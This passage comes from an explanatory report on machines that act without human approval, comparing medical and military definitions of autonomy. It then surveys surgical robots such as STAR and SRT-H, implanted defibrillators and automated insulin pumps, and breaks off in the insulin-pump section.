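# Robots that act without human approval in medicine and on battlefields: supervision and accountability

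## What counts as a robot deciding without human approval?

A robot, in the broad sense used here, is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses a response and carries it out physically. A person still controls most robots in medicine and war moment by moment, but some act without that control. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when the rhythm turns deadly, usually with no doctor nearby. Some surgical robots mill bone by themselves along a path that a surgeon approved beforehand. Some missiles and drones steer themselves through the last stretch to a target, and a smaller number also choose the target.

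Saying that a machine "chooses" is shorthand for saying that software, not a person, determines how it responds to what its sensors detect. Doctors, officers, regulators and courts mostly want to know how much a person decided in advance and whether anyone could still intervene. Medicine and the military have each developed their own terms for this, and several of the terms they share mean different things in each field.

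### Robots without arms or wheels

Shape is a poor guide to what counts as a robot, although everyday speech reserves the word for things with arms, legs or wheels. One international definition of an industrial robot requires some degree of autonomy. The best-known surgical robot, the da Vinci, does not meet this definition because its arms only reproduce the movements of the surgeon's hands. The old engineering formula "sense-think-act" is a better guide. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) link this formula to danger, writing that the risk of a malfunction hurting a patient rises as human oversight shrinks and the machine takes over more of the perceiving, deciding and acting.

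An implanted defibrillator fits the formula. So does a closed-loop insulin pump, which repeatedly takes readings from a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose by itself. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, took a similarly wide view in *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report for manufacturers. The report covers any electrical medical device with a degree of autonomy, whether or not it counts as a robot. Its worked examples include a bone-reshaping robot, a radiotherapy machine and the automated external defibrillator found in stations, which analyses a collapsed person's heartbeat.

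A homing missile also counts, because its seeker senses, its software steers and its warhead acts. It destroys itself in the process, but this does not change which decisions people made and which the software made. Land mines also sense and act, but the main US policy on autonomous weapons does not apply to them.

A system counts as a robot here only if it acts physically. Software that only recommends a diagnosis or lists possible targets does not count, however much weight people give to its output. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US definition of an autonomous weapon should also include the software that commands drones and assigns their targets, because the lethal choice increasingly happens there.

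### What a person can approve

The phrase "without human approval" is ambiguous because people can approve different things. A person may approve a specific action, such as a cut, dose, shock or strike, before it happens. Or a person may approve a plan, which is a defined sequence or class of actions that the machine then carries out. For example, a surgeon may approve a cutting path without approving each pass of the cutter.

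Sometimes a person approves the use of a machine but not its individual actions. A cardiologist who implants a defibrillator decides that the patient should have one and chooses its settings, but does not approve the shock it delivers two years later. US military policy allows the same arrangement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the human judgment the policy requires can consist of assessing the operational environment and deciding to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

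Approving a plan and approving a machine's use differ only in degree, according to how much the person knew about the eventual act. A surgeon's cutting plan covers one bone on one morning, down to the millimetre. A defibrillator's settings are also a plan of sorts, to shock the heart if a certain condition arises, but that may happen next week or never. Weapons vary in the same way, from a missile launched at one vehicle to a drone sent to search an area for anything of a certain kind.

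### In, on and out of the loop

Approval concerns what a person agreed to beforehand. A separate set of terms, common in writing on both AI and weapons, describes the person's role when the machine acts. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person watching it steps in. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can stop it in time.

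The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe ways of running a machine, and one machine may allow several. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Brian Cox on a weapon that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can go through the whole mission by itself while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still had to decide whether to attack once the Altius had identified a possible target, so in practice the operator was in the loop.

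The label also depends on which action is meant. A surgeon whose robot mills bone to an approved plan is in the loop for the plan but on the loop for each pass of the cutter. People who don't specify the action can describe the same arrangement in opposite ways. The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not released to the public, is one example. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine describes "human in the loop" systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", and contrasts them with systems where AI initiates actions and people monitor. Initiating is a looser standard than approving, because anyone who presses a start button has initiated everything that follows, including the parts they could not foresee.

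### The medical scale from 0 to 5

Surgeons and engineers more often use a numbered scale. Carmakers already had one for self-driving vehicles when Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots as one possible framework, to stimulate discussion. The levels are as follows.

- Level 0, no autonomy: the machine follows the user's commands. Tele-operated robots belong here, even those that scale down the surgeon's hand movements, because the output is still the motion the surgeon wanted.
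- Level 1, robot assistance: the person keeps continuous control while the machine guides or steadies, for instance with software limits that keep a tool inside a permitted zone.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the person starts a particular task and the robot performs it. The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, the robot sews, and the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the machine works out strategies for a task, and a person picks one or approves the machine's pick. The robot can then carry on without close oversight.
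- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a surgeon in training operates under a senior one.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot needs no human and can perform an entire operation or, on a broad reading, everything a general surgeon does. In 2017 the editorial placed this in the realm of science fiction.

The level number measures how much of a medical task the machine takes on, but it is less informative about whether a person approves what the machine does. Level 3 is supposed to require a person to approve a strategy, yet one of the editorial's examples is a powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's direct attention. No one approves a strategy in that case, unless putting on the leg counts as approval.

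Later writers have adjusted the scale, and their numbers no longer match. Yang and colleagues put tele-operated surgery at level 0, but *Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 paper on operating rooms, puts it at level 1. A review of American surgical robots, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reserves level 0 for operations without robotic equipment. The levels differ more for robots that cut bone to a plan. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns level 2 to a dental robot that drills the jaw to a preoperative plan under a clinician's supervision, while *Surgery 4.0* assigns level 4 to orthopaedic robots that mill bone to a surgeon-validated plan, also under supervision.

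Level 2 fits the milling robot better under the 2017 wording, because the robot performs a task that a person has defined and started, and it makes no medical decision. But some revisions describe level 4 as carrying out a complete procedure on a plan that a human has approved, and the robot comes much closer to meeting that description. A level number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the scale it comes from.

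### Four functions instead of one number

The IEC report bases a device's degree of autonomy on four separate functions, which Nagy and Haidegger (2022) list in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. Generating means coming up with possible ways to reach the goal, and selecting means choosing one. Executing means carrying it out, and monitoring means collecting information on how the execution is going.

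Each function is classified by whether a person does it, the machine does it, or they share it. Nagy and Haidegger point out that the six-level scale simplifies this scheme. It combines the answers for four functions into one digit, so two robots with the same digit may divide the work with their users quite differently.

The IEC intended the four functions for medical equipment, but none is specific to medicine. They can describe a missile just as well, so they are the most useful common measure for medicine and the battlefield.

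### The three American weapon categories

No international forum has agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The most cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Engaging a target means attacking it, and selecting targets means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack.

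A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on them at the end, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

"Fire and forget" missiles fall into this category, including those whose seeker locks on only after launch. Including the latter is generous, because once the seeker switches on, the missile attacks what the seeker finds in its field of view. The directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the operator's chosen target is the only thing there.

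An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The glossary still counts these weapons as autonomous, because they select and engage targets with no further input once someone has switched them on.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons as having a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop. This pairing is handy, but it can obscure the fact that supervised weapons are also autonomous. Under it, a fire-and-forget missile also counts as having a human in the loop, which is right at launch, but people may be unable to stop the missile during its flight.

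Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends a good deal on the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after "that column of tanks on the bridge" has therefore selected the targets, but if the target is "any tank of that model", the machine does the selecting and the weapon is autonomous.

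The directive does not settle some cases that fall in between. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and software would have to judge which nearby tanks had belonged to it.

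Some weapons can operate with or without human approval. Just Security argues that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through the choice to let it act alone, and the Altius shows how that choice can change. The directive's wording is stricter, since it includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes among the autonomous weapons that need approval from senior officials.

The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS. No revised text had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

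### The same four questions for a robot and a missile

Suppose planning software drafts a path for milling the cavity for a hip implant, the surgeon corrects and approves the path, and a robot does the milling while the surgeon watches. Suppose also that a soldier picks out one tank and fires a fire-and-forget missile at it. The IEC's functions divide the work in these two cases as follows.

| Function | Robot milling bone to an approved plan | Homing missile fired at one chosen tank |
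|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Shared: software drafts a path, the surgeon corrects it | Person: the soldier looks for possible targets |
| Select an option | Person: the surgeon approves the path | Person: the soldier picks the tank |
| Execute the option | Machine: the robot removes the bone | Machine: the missile flies, homes in and explodes |
| Monitor the execution | Shared: the robot tracks its position, the surgeon watches and can stop it | Machine: the seeker follows the tank, and nobody can call the missile back |

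In both columns, a person selects and a machine executes. The last row differs, because the surgeon can still halt the robot but the soldier cannot stop the missile. US policy nevertheless puts the missile in its less autonomous category, because it defines that category by the second row alone.

If the soldier's instruction is instead "any tank of that model in the valley", the machine selects the target and the weapon becomes autonomous, even though the missile, its seeker and its warhead are unchanged. If the soldier also has a radio link and an abort button, the bottom row becomes shared, and the weapon is still autonomous but now operator-supervised.

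The medical scale would classify such changes differently, because it is based on how much of the whole task the machine does. The missile fired at one chosen tank resembles level 2, in which a person defines and starts the task, but level 2 assumes that a surgeon watches and can intervene. No medical level quite describes a machine that does one simple thing on a person's order and then cannot be stopped.

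The term "full autonomy" causes the most confusion. On the medical scale, it means a machine with the competence of a surgeon. In the *Defense Primer*, it means a weapon with a human out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. A crude weapon that attacks whatever emits the right signal can therefore be fully autonomous in the military sense, while a much more sophisticated surgical robot is at level 2 on the medical scale.

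The Pentagon's test gives an equally odd result when applied to medicine. If the patient counts as the target, a doctor selected the target of an implanted defibrillator on the day of the operation. The device decides only whether and when to fire, and the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to control the timing of a shot. By that reasoning, a device that shocks a human heart without anyone approving the shock would count as only semi-autonomous. In medicine, a person has nearly always chosen the patient, and the open questions are what the machine will do and when. The US weapon definitions were written for the opposite worry, that a machine might choose whom or what to attack.

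## What do surgical robots decide for themselves today?

Most surgical robots decide very little. The arms of a da Vinci follow the surgeon's hands. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Surgie, the robot that took part in operations in July 2026, is humanoid, but a surgeon steered it too.

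A much smaller group of machines cuts or irradiates tissue by itself once a surgeon has approved a plan. Some have been in use for decades. Laboratories now have a third kind of robot, which has learned from recordings of human operators how to grasp, clip and cut, and which follows no fixed path.

### The robots that American regulators have cleared

The most careful count is *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a 2024 review by Audrey Lee and three colleagues in New York. They looked for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 in three databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale. From 37,981 records, they read 6,445 documents in full and identified 49 distinct robots. One researcher did all the screening. The team then rated each robot by its most autonomous function.

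Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were classified as level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four (8%) reached level 2 and three (6%) reached level 3. None reached level 4 or 5.

| Robot | Level | What it does by itself | First US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSolution One | 3 | Drafts a plan for a knee or hip implant and mills the bone | 2015 |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes where to sample the prostate and positions the needle guide | 2011 |
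| ARTAS iX | 3 | Finds and harvests hair follicles for transplant | 2011 |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, inside a mapped area | 2017 |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements during knee surgery | 2023 |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes some set movements while a doctor steers instruments through blood vessels | 2012 |
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery | 2017 |

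All three level 3 robots had their first clearance by 2015, so the highest level of autonomy on the American market did not rise in the following eight years. Machine learning also contributes little to the autonomy in the table. Lee and colleagues found it mentioned in the FDA documents of only two robots, where the software helped with tasks such as aligning the patient, moving the camera and taking measurements. For every robot at level 2 or 3, the surgeon still reviews the automatic actions and decides which ones the robot will carry out.

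Later publications describe much the same situation. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) still placed surgical robots almost entirely at level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts most commercial systems at level 0, but only because it numbers the levels differently.

### Cutting to an approved plan

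Bone is the easiest tissue for a robot to work on by itself because it keeps its shape, so a scan from the previous week still matches the bone on the operating table. ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot, hollowed out the thigh bone to receive the stem of an artificial hip. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*, a review covering the early history of surgical robots, reports that it did this more effectively than surgeons working by hand, though patients later sued over ROBODOC operations. The TSolution One is its successor.

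After approving the milling path and before starting the robot, the surgeon has to register the bone, which means showing the robot exactly where the bone lies so that its position can be matched to the plan. Once milling starts, the robot does not decide what to remove. If the surgeon has registered the bone slightly wrong, the robot will mill the wrong place with the same precision.

The AquaBeam applies the same idea to soft tissue. The surgeon views the prostate by ultrasound and through a scope, and marks the contour, angle and depth of the tissue to remove. A robotically controlled waterjet then removes the marked tissue. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, note that the system cannot work outside the surgeon's limits.

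Laser eye surgery is robotic, though it is so routine that few people think of it that way. The surgeon enters the settings and docks the eye, which holds it in position against the machine. A femtosecond laser cuts a thin flap in the cornea, then an excimer laser reshapes the layer underneath by vaporising tiny amounts of it. *Surgery 4.0* describes both steps as a programmed sequence that the surgeon supervises but does not perform by hand.

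In radiosurgery, clinicians plan a dose of radiation strong enough to destroy a target inside the skull, and a robotic machine delivers it without an incision while they supervise. As with the laser and the milling robot, clinicians make the important decisions before the treatment starts.

The ARTAS iX, a hair-transplant robot, is a partial exception. Its manufacturer says it tracks each follicle, adjusts when the patient moves and realigns itself for every graft. It probably makes more small choices during treatment than bone-cutting robots do, and the patient loses a hair if one of those choices is wrong.

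### Why the same robot gets a 3 and a 4

*Surgery 4.0* rates both bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, and describes radiosurgery as following the same pattern. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at level 3 and nothing higher. The two sources disagree about the robot's level even though they describe what it does in nearly the same words.

*Surgery 4.0* bases its rating on whether the surgeon or the machine changes the tissue. It gives milling, laser surgery and radiosurgery a high rating because the machine does this under supervision. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan. On their scale, a level 4 robot must itself choose the best plan for the patient, monitor the operation, adjust the plan during it, and be able to finish without the surgeon stepping in. The surgeon only approves the plan and supervises. The TSolution One is at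 level 3 because it leaves more of the planning to the surgeon, who can revise its draft.

By this standard an eye laser would probably be at level 2, since it works from settings that the surgeon supplies. But the review lists no eye laser among its level 2 and 3 robots, and it includes no radiosurgery machines because Lee and colleagues left out robots that treat without an incision. The two papers disagree partly because they cover different machines.

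Other authors mostly agree with the lower numbers. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a 2024 review that uses the original 2017 scale, found no examples of level 4. But people using the same scale can still disagree. Khanna and colleagues adopt the scale of Lee and colleagues and repeat their totals, but describe the AquaBeam as level 3, while Lee's table lists it as level 2.

The lower rating is more informative about what a robot decides. *Surgery 4.0* itself acknowledges that the autonomy in these machines is programmed, not learned, and a programmed sequence is a human decision that a machine carries out later. But the paper also rightly points out something that talk about the future tends to overlook, which is that patients have for years accepted machines that cut them while no one is operating the controls.

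### STAR: stitching a moving bowel

A bowel stretches, slides and moves with every breath, so a surgical robot's planned path can quickly become wrong. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, was the first prominent attempt to deal with this in living animals. In an early version, researchers placed fluorescent tags in the bowel, and a near-infrared camera tracked them while a second camera recorded the scene in three dimensions. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* explains that the robot made its own stitching plan and adjusted it as the tissue moved. Its developers had programmed it for only one procedure, based on the techniques of expert surgeons.

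The version the team published in 2022 joined two ends of bowel in live pigs by keyhole surgery. Khanna and colleagues describe two arms, one with a stitching tool and one with two cameras. A neural network uses the camera images and near-infrared markers to find where the stitches should go and to detect when the tissue shifts. The robot times its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor helps it pull each stitch to the right tension. The surgeon picks one of the proposed plans, changes it if necessary and starts the robot.

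In four pigs, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did and took more consistent bites of tissue, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, an August 2026 review. But it often needed a second try. In live animals, STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*.

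STAR still fits the older pattern of approval. It generates the options, and a surgeon selects one before the needle touches anything.

### SRT-H: no path to approve

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, is an exception to that pattern. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, built it for gallbladder removal, an operation that surgeons perform about 700,000 times a year in the United States. The software controls a da Vinci surgical robot in place of a surgeon. Its task is to clip and cut the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder, a delicate 17-step stage in the middle of the operation.

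SRT-H has an upper neural network, which decides what should happen next and puts it into words, and a lower one, which turns those words into arm movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the upper network runs every three seconds on the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, along with a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the correction is needed. The lower network receives the correction if the flag is yes and the next step if it is no. It combines this instruction with fresh images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the robot's wrists to generate roughly two seconds of arm movement.

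Both networks learned by imitation. People operated the robot for about 17 hours on gallbladders from 34 pigs, and annotators cut the recordings into some 16,000 short labelled sequences. (The *SRT-H* project page lists about 18,000 demonstrations.) Some demonstrations began with the operator deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, then showing how to recover.

The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had never encountered, all outside the body. It completed every step on all eight without anyone steering it. It made errors and corrected them. It once aimed a clip at both tubes at once, then moved to take only one. It also overshot a target with the clip applier and missed the gallbladder with the grasper, and recovered both times.

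Recovering from mistakes matters because errors compound. A robot that gets each step right 97% of the time but cannot fix a mistake would finish all 17 steps in only about 60% of operations. In tests, the upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time and judged correctly whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction from 18 possibilities only 70% of the time, but a poor correction need not ruin the operation when the network can issue another three seconds later.

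SRT-H performed only the clipping and cutting, and it paused so that people could load clips and swap its tools, as a nurse normally would. News reports overstated this result, typically with headlines like ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help*. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%, at 95% confidence.

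The comparison with a human surgeon was smaller still, involving only one expert. SRT-H took about 41% longer than the expert but moved less and more smoothly. Both used instruments that mimicked clipping and cutting without doing either, so that they could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers only movement and does not show which of them would have done the better operation. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the team ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene if something happened.

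A surgeon can inspect a milling robot's path to the millimetre before the operation, but SRT-H produces its path during the operation, two seconds at a time, from camera images. A surgeon could agree to SRT-H's list of 17 steps and override the robot with spoken corrections, but could not check in advance where the scissors would close.

### Learning robots in 2026

Researchers have since tried the same general approach on other tasks, with mixed results. Nelson and colleagues pooled 780 hours of recordings from 20 kinds of robot and more than 50 institutions, the largest open collection of its kind. They used it to train GR00T-H, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. GR00T-H succeeded in 25% of trials on a test that required a complete piece of suturing, which no other model they tried could finish. On a longer sequence of 29 suturing steps, on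 tissue outside the body, it averaged 64% success. Nelson and colleagues call current models fragile.

Some groups have the more modest aim of automating the surgical assistant's work. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to hold bowel out of the way. The surgeon points to a spot with an instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel there, waits until the surgeon has taken hold of the other end, and pulls it straight. It completed the whole task in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial abdomen and in 12 of 15 attempts on pig bowel outside the body. Two general-purpose robot models failed all 20 attempts on the artificial abdomen, and one of them made movements that the team called dangerous. Mazza and colleagues also showed examples of the robot working during surgery on live pigs, but gave no success rate.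 By pointing, the surgeon in effect approves a specific action, so a human is more firmly in the loop than with the bone-milling machines already in hospitals.

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a cheap robot arm to pick up the loose thread after each stitch. The arm succeeded in 50 to 75% of attempts on a silicone pad, depending on which of four models controlled it. It mostly failed by reaching too far or not far enough. With the best model, the arm and a surgeon working together completed 92% of the stitches.

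Autonomy has gone furthest in moving the camera, an even simpler task. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, published in September 2026, reports that software controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete operations on living bodies. The view was consistently better than with human assistance, and the workload felt lighter.

Yee and colleagues fixed small motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. A neural network trained on those recordings then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits, with electrosurgery (cutting tissue with electric current) switched on. As far as the team knows, no learned system had done this in a living animal before.

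The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. It was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds each time, and the current was on for three to five of those seconds. The surgeon first positioned the instruments, then handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which phase came next: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. Current could flow only if several conditions held at once, including a closed jaw on the cutting instrument and a safety interlock controlled by an operator. So a person approved the start of the cutting phase, and the network determined exactly where and when to cut.

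Yee and colleagues had also wanted software to recognise the phases of the operation, which a surgeon does without thinking. The system could carry out the cut itself, but on the live rabbits the software agreed with the surgeon about the phase only 24.6% of the time.

### From the bench to a patient

In the experiments described here, none of the learning robots that grasp or cut was tested on a patient. Tissue on a bench is easier to work on in several ways, including that it doesn't bleed. The SRT-H team poured red dye over a gallbladder to imitate blood, and the robot coped well even though it had never trained on such images. That is a fair test of whether red liquid confuses the cameras. In a real bleed, blood keeps flowing and obscures its source, and the bleeding has to be stopped. SRT-H had learned to clip, cut and correct its aim, but not to find a leaking vessel.

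Living tissue also moves and is hard to see. STAR timed its stitches to breathing, but it relied on markers and special cameras to do so. SRT-H needs no markers, but it needs the cameras on its wrists. Mazza and colleagues point out that keyhole surgery often leaves room for only a single view through the endoscope, so they trained their robot without wrist cameras.

Training on dead tissue may not carry over to live tissue either. Yee and colleagues first trained their network on recordings from rabbit cadavers. This helped when they used only a few recordings from live animals, but made almost no difference when they used all of them. They conclude that a robot meant to operate on live tissue has to learn from it.

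In their simulator tests, the usual quick check for judging such robots would have favored the worst in one series of designs. The check measures how closely a network's predicted movements match those of the human demonstrator. Across the series, this match kept improving while the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

Khanna and colleagues stress that even routine operations bring anatomical surprises, from natural variation to the traces of earlier surgery. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a robot try to cut the correct tube on gallbladders where the duct and the artery had swapped places or were still partly buried in tissue. Robots trained only on a plastic model often headed for the wrong tube. Adding video of surgery on real tissue raised the average success rate by 41.7 percentage points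 on normal gallbladders but by only 23.3 points on the abnormal ones. Chen and colleagues say that success on real tissue could still improve a lot. More video should help, but few recordings will show rare anatomy.

The last difference is that some mistakes are permanent. In the SRT-H paper, the robot corrects missed grasps and badly aimed clips before anything irreversible has happened. If a robot cuts the wrong duct, it can't try again, and a surgeon has to take over and repair the damage.

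The fourth rabbit needed a surgeon because one of the robot's arms was close to the limit of what its joints could do at the handover, and the control software shut it down before the network had made any movements. The team finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

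## Which medical devices act on a patient with no clinician approving the action?

Some medical devices act with much less human approval than surgical robots do. Implanted defibrillators and automated insulin pumps treat people at home and in their sleep, with no clinician watching. For a while, a sedation machine called Sedasys did part of an anaesthetist's job in a handful of American hospitals.

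### How a defibrillator decides to shock

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin and reads the heart's electrical signals through a wire. It is mainly meant to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient passes out within seconds and dies within minutes, so there is no time to ask a doctor. For the same reason, some defensive guns fire at incoming missiles without human approval.

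The device measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart beats faster than a rate the doctor has set, for longer than a set time, the software checks where the rhythm starts, because fast rhythms from the upper chambers (the atria) are rarely deadly and usually don't call for a shock. To check this, many devices compare the timing of the upper and lower chambers, and compare the shape of each beat's signal with a stored sample of the patient's normal beat. If the rhythm looks dangerous, the device may first try a burst of rapid, painless pacing pulses. If it doesn't try pacing, it charges for several seconds and delivers the shock.

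The device sometimes delivers an inappropriate shock. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, a 2025 review, defines a shock as appropriate if it responds to a fast ventricular rhythm that meets the programmed criteria, and otherwise as inappropriate. A fast rhythm from the atria, a misread signal or a faulty wire can cause an inappropriate shock. Patients often find shocks traumatic. One older trial linked inappropriate shocks to a doubled risk of death, though the heart disease that set off the shocks probably explains some of that link.

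*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a case in which the device's timing and shape checks both failed. Doctors had set the device to respond at about 162 beats a minute because the patient had previously had a dangerous rhythm at that rate. Later the patient's atria began beating chaotically and drove the ventricles to the same rate. The timing check wrongly found that the atria and ventricles were beating independently, which is a sign of a ventricular rhythm. The shape check found less than a 70% match with the stored beat, and the device delivered a shock.

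### Fewer treatments, fewer deaths

Doctors used to set defibrillators to react quickly. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed any delay could let a dangerous rhythm get worse, and they accepted that reacting quickly would cause more inappropriate shocks.

The MADIT-RIT trial (2012) tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. With the conventional setting, the device treated a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds and anything faster after one second. With the high-rate setting, it treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. With the delayed setting, it waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at higher rates.

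Over an average of 1.4 years, the high-rate setting cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment (pacing or a shock) by 79% compared with the conventional setting, and the delayed setting cut it by 76%. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting and 44% lower with the delayed setting, but the 44% difference could have been due to chance.

The new settings also reduced appropriate treatments, without making patients worse off. The American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), takes this as a sign that many of the slower ventricular rhythms stop by themselves. So a shock can be appropriate by definition and still be unnecessary. The summary describes the results as hypothesis-generating and suggests that the pacing pulses may also do harm.

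Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial on the trial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. The trial changed only a few numerical settings, which people had chosen long before any shock.

*Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients at one hospital for a median of more than four years. About one in eight received an appropriate shock. Inappropriate shocks were about a fifth as common as appropriate ones and had become rarer over time.

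The rates are higher for some newer designs that keep the wire outside the heart, where it picks up more stray signals. One such device gave 9.8% of patients an inappropriate shock within a year in its main trial, according to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*. Its maker then added software to filter out signals from the atria, which a simulation suggested would cut inappropriate shocks by 29%. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, a later study of patients in ordinary care, found a rate of 7.1%. That is close to the predicted reduction, although the two studies followed different patients. In about 40% of the inappropriate shock episodes, the device reacted to electrical signals from outside the heart.

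Young patients also have high rates of inappropriate shocks. In a Swedish national study, *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age*, 25 of 120 patients (21%) had at least one.

### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. Too little insulin lets their blood glucose climb, and too much can make them unconscious or kill them. An automated insulin pump therefore makes small but potentially dangerous dosing decisions all day.

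A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. Software predicts where the level is heading, and an insulin pump raises, lowers or stops the steady supply of background insulin. Many pumps can also add a correction dose. The cycle repeats with each new reading. Control-IQ+, the software on Tandem Diabetes Care's Tandem Mobi pump, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead (*Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*). The original Control-IQ stopped background insulin if it predicted a level below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It could give at most one automatic correction an hour, and only 60% of the calculated dose.

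Most commercial systems are "hybrid" because the patient must still manage meals. Before eating, the patient estimates the carbohydrates in the meal and enters the number, and the pump calculates a dose for the patient to confirm. The patient, rather than a clinician, therefore approves the largest doses. Patients often estimate wrongly or forget to enter the number.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) was the main early trial of Control-IQ. It assigned 112 patients to the automated system and 56 to a glucose sensor and an ordinary pump. After six months, the automated group spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, up from 61% before the trial, while the other group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time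 with low glucose. A later meta-analysis of seven trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found a benefit of similar size.

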